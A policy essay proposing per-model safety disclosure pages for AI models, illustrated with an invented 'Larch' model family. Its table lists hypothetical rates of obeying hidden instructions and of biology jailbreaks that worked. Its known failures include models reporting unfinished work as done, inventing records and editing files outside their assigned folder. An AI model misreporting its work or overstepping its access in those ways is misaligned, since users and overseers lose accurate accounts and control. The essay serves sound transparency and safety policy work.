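A page for each model is useful only if people use it. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined 18 disclosure policies, from restaurant grades to toxic pollution reports, to find out why some worked and others didn't. They concluded that people use new information when it is worth their trouble, fits the way they already make a decision, and is easy to understand. For disclosure to work, the company then has to notice that customers are choosing differently and improve its product.

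Their best example is Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to display a hygiene grade in the window since 1998. Early research found that restaurants with high grades earned more and those with a C earned less. Kitchens became cleaner, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illnesses. Diners see the grade when choosing where to eat, and they know from school what a C means.

Safety sheets for workplace chemicals did much worse. In one study, workers understood only about 60% of the information. Many also had little use for it, because they couldn't easily change jobs or persuade their managers to buy different chemicals.

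The summary should appear on the price list, or in the menu where a programmer selects a model, since few companies choosing a model will search a separate safety website. The summary might have some effect even if few people read it. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) cites research showing that some chemical companies cut toxic pollution before the public or press had reacted to the disclosed figures.

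Fung and colleagues say disclosure works best for risks where society can accept different results for different people. Congress banned leaded petrol instead of labelling it, because labels would have left some children exposed to more lead than others. A help desk can reasonably accept a few more wrong answers in return for a lower price. But nobody should be able to make that trade with a model that helps people build biological weapons, so for that risk a regulator also needs the power to act on what developers disclose.

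### The Larch family

Suppose a large developer sells three models. Larch 4 is the flagship, and Larch 4 Mini is a small model trained to imitate its answers. Larch 4 Code is the flagship with extra training on software, and it has no hacking filter because the developer sells it only to vetted security companies. The models and all their figures are invented.

The developer publishes a one-page summary for each model and one technical report for the family, and gives the regulator a confidential annex. The table shows the three summaries side by side. For every test, a higher figure is worse.

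| Field | Larch 4 | Larch 4 Mini | Larch 4 Code | Can siblings share the entry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 4.0, 12 May | 4.0, 12 May | 4.0, 2 June | No |
| Relation to siblings | The original | New small network trained on Larch 4's answers | Larch 4 with extra training on code | No |
| Intended uses | Research, writing, long office tasks | Sorting messages, customer support | Finding and fixing software flaws | Only the list of banned uses |
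| Test: obeyed hidden instructions | 2% | 9% | 4% | No |
| Test: biology jailbreaks that worked, filters off | 3% | 22% | 4% | No |
| Test: built a working attack on a known flaw | 30% | 2% | 41% | No |
| Test: completed expert biology tasks | 18% | Not run; below Larch 4 on every easier test | Not run; same as Larch 4 on every easier test | Yes, with a reason |
| Safeguards | Biology and hacking filters | Same filters | Biology filter only | Only where the filter is the same |
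| Known failures | Reports unfinished work as done | Invents order details when records are missing | Edits files outside its assigned folder | No |
| Not tested | Tasks longer than a day | Tasks longer than an hour; expert biology | Medical questions; expert biology | Only gaps common to all |
| Outside testers | A government institute | None | A security firm | No |
| Incidents | None known | One: gave a customer's address to a stranger | None known | No |
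| Last update | 12 May | 9 July | 2 June | No |

Very little of the page can be shared between models. Mini has the same filters as the flagship, but jailbreaks get past its own refusals seven times as often. Code's biology results are close to the flagship's, but its hacking results are worse, and it lacks the filter that might have made up for them. A company planning to let Mini read customers' emails would see the 9% and could add its own protection or pay for the larger model.

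Buyers would learn less about this family under Anthropic's 2026 proposal. Mini would probably not need a system card, since it is weaker than the flagship and has the same filters. Code is less well protected, but it would not need a card either, because the requirement covers only models on general release and Code is for vetted customers. Both would appear in the six-monthly risk report, but that report must cover only biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. It could leave out how often Mini follows hidden instructions.

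The technical report, by contrast, can be mostly shared. It describes each test once, ideally to the standard of STREAM, and explains how the developer trained the three models. It also gives the margin of error for each result, which the summary has no room for. If the developer made 500 attempts to hijack each model with hidden instructions, the 95% margin on the difference between Larch 4 and Code is

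1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 500 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 500) ≈ 0.021

or 2.1 percentage points. The gap between them is two points, so it could be chance. Mini's gap of seven points is much too large for that.

When a developer applies one model's result to another, it has to explain why in the report. It also has to say which model produced each figure. Anthropic already does this in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, where it generally tests Mythos to measure the underlying ability and Fable to measure what ordinary customers get.

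The report should also state in advance what score would change the developer's decision. Mowshowitz found that the biology results for Mythos 5.2 lacked such a statement.

The annex holds what would help an attacker or a competitor: the jailbreaks that worked, the most dangerous test questions, the models' exact sizes and the full incident reports. Anthropic suggests a good limit on this secrecy, which is that someone who reads only the public report should judge the level of risk about the same as someone who has seen everything. An independent evaluator would read both versions and say publicly whether the redactions matter. Anthropic's own August risk report arguably failed part of this test, because examples missing from the public version lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring.

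### When a new entry is due

The developer should publish a new entry before any change that could make the page inaccurate. The entry should compare the changed model with the last version the developer fully tested, so that a series of small changes can't add up to a large one that nobody reports.

| Change | New entry? | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Halves Mini's price | No | Nothing, if the model and its safeguards stay the same |
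| Retrains Mini as version 4.1 | Yes, before release | Repeats the tests on the page and shows old and new results together |
| Removes Larch 4's hacking filter | Yes, before removal | Changes the safeguards entry and tests how many harmful requests now get an answer |

If the developer made Mini cheaper by compressing it, for example by storing its numbers less precisely, customers are getting a different model and the developer has to repeat the tests.

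The retrained version, Mini 4.1, might obey hidden instructions in 6% of cases instead of 9%, but biology jailbreaks might work 29% of the time instead of 22%. Customers would want to know both. Anthropic's 2025 documents differ on whether such an update needs a new card. The draft law requires one for a substantial new capability, which Mini 4.1 doesn't have. The accompanying article says developers should update the card if they have "substantially revised" the model.

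Removing the filter does not change Larch 4's ability to build attacks, so the 2025 draft would probably not require a new card. The 2026 proposal would, because it also covers changes that weaken safeguards. Updating a card for this reason is practical. Anthropic revised Fable 5's system card two days after launch because it had changed how one safeguard worked, and it listed the revisions under the date.

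The rule has to cover loosened filters too, or a developer could keep a filter that blocks almost nothing. The drop in blocked requests between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, for example, could mean that the filters make fewer mistakes or that they let more harmful requests through. A new entry would give the share of harmful requests that get through and the share of harmless ones that the filter blocks for each version, so that readers could check which explanation is right.

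### Cost, attackers and gaming

Small developers may object to the cost. Suppose a full report takes 1,000 hours of work, and a summary with its own tests takes 150. Three separate reports would take 3,000 hours, while one shared report and three summaries would take

1,000 + 3 × 150 = 1,450

hours. That is still too much for a company with ten employees. Such a company could publish only the summary and write "not tested" where that is true. If it had adapted a larger developer's model, it could borrow the original results and test whatever its own training might have changed.

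Even a page full of "not tested" entries would warn a buyer. The cut-off for the full report is harder to choose. Anthropic's suggested revenue threshold rose from about $100 million in 2025 to $500 million in 2026, so a developer with $200 million in revenue would have been covered under the 2025 threshold, but under the 2026 one only if it spent heavily on research.

The Reason Foundation also worries that companies will file reports only to meet a requirement. It points out that SB 53 makes large developers send the state a quarterly summary even when nothing has changed. The Larch summaries avoid this because only a change or an incident requires a new entry.

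A published summary could also help attackers. Anyone who reads that biology jailbreaks work on Mini 22% of the time knows which Larch model to attack. They could learn this by testing all three models, but the developer doesn't need to make it easier. The regulator could let the developer withhold such a figure briefly while it fixes the weakness, as long as the developer states in the summary that a figure is missing. The jailbreaks themselves belong in the annex.

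Regulators shouldn't accept every such request, though. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, warn that organisations can use worries about gaming and trade secrets to hide self-serving behaviour. They discuss decision-making algorithms, but AI developers have the same temptation. A model's weakness to hidden instructions is embarrassing as well as dangerous, so the company shouldn't be the only judge of why it wants to withhold that information.

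Developers could also game the tests by training a model to do well on the published ones and neglecting everything else. Weil and colleagues describe a similar problem in health care, where hospitals that must publish some safety results may turn away high-risk patients or let unreported risks grow. Keeping some test questions secret and replacing them regularly would help.

Outside checks would also help. Fung and colleagues note that nobody systematically audited American companies' toxic pollution figures, so nobody knew how accurate they were. But a developer that picks its own auditor may look for a lenient one. Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

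### Outdated tests and open weights

A standard form could also lock in bad tests. Fung and colleagues call this a "tyranny of outdated benchmarks". The best protection is for the law to fix the fields on the page and let a regulator revise the tests each year. American fuel economy labels show that this can work. In 2005, regulators settled on a new way to measure fuel use that they expected to lower some cars' ratings by as much as 20%, but buyers could still look for miles per gallon. When a test changes, the developer should run both the old and new versions once, so that readers can tell whether a lower score comes from a harder test or a worse model.

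Some risks don't have a good test. For example, there isn't yet a single agreed measure of how deceptive a model is. Weil and colleagues advise governments to look for other approaches in such cases. The summary should describe in words what testers saw, under known failures, because a percentage would look more reliable than it was.

The design works least well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. If the developer released Mini's weights, users could delete its filters and train away its refusals. The 22% figure would then mean very little, because an attacker wouldn't need a jailbreak. The developer should instead seriously try to remove the safeguards and report what the model can do without them. The Future of Life Institute already grades companies on how well they protect safeguards from this kind of retraining. Mini's developer should also have to run the expert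 biology test it was allowed to skip, since the model's lack of ability might be the only protection left.

Releasing version 4.1 doesn't remove 4.0 from anyone's computer, so the old summary has to stay online. Whoever publishes an altered copy should write a new entry for it, but an anonymous uploader probably won't. The regulator and outside testers therefore need to see the results while the developer can still decide not to release the weights.
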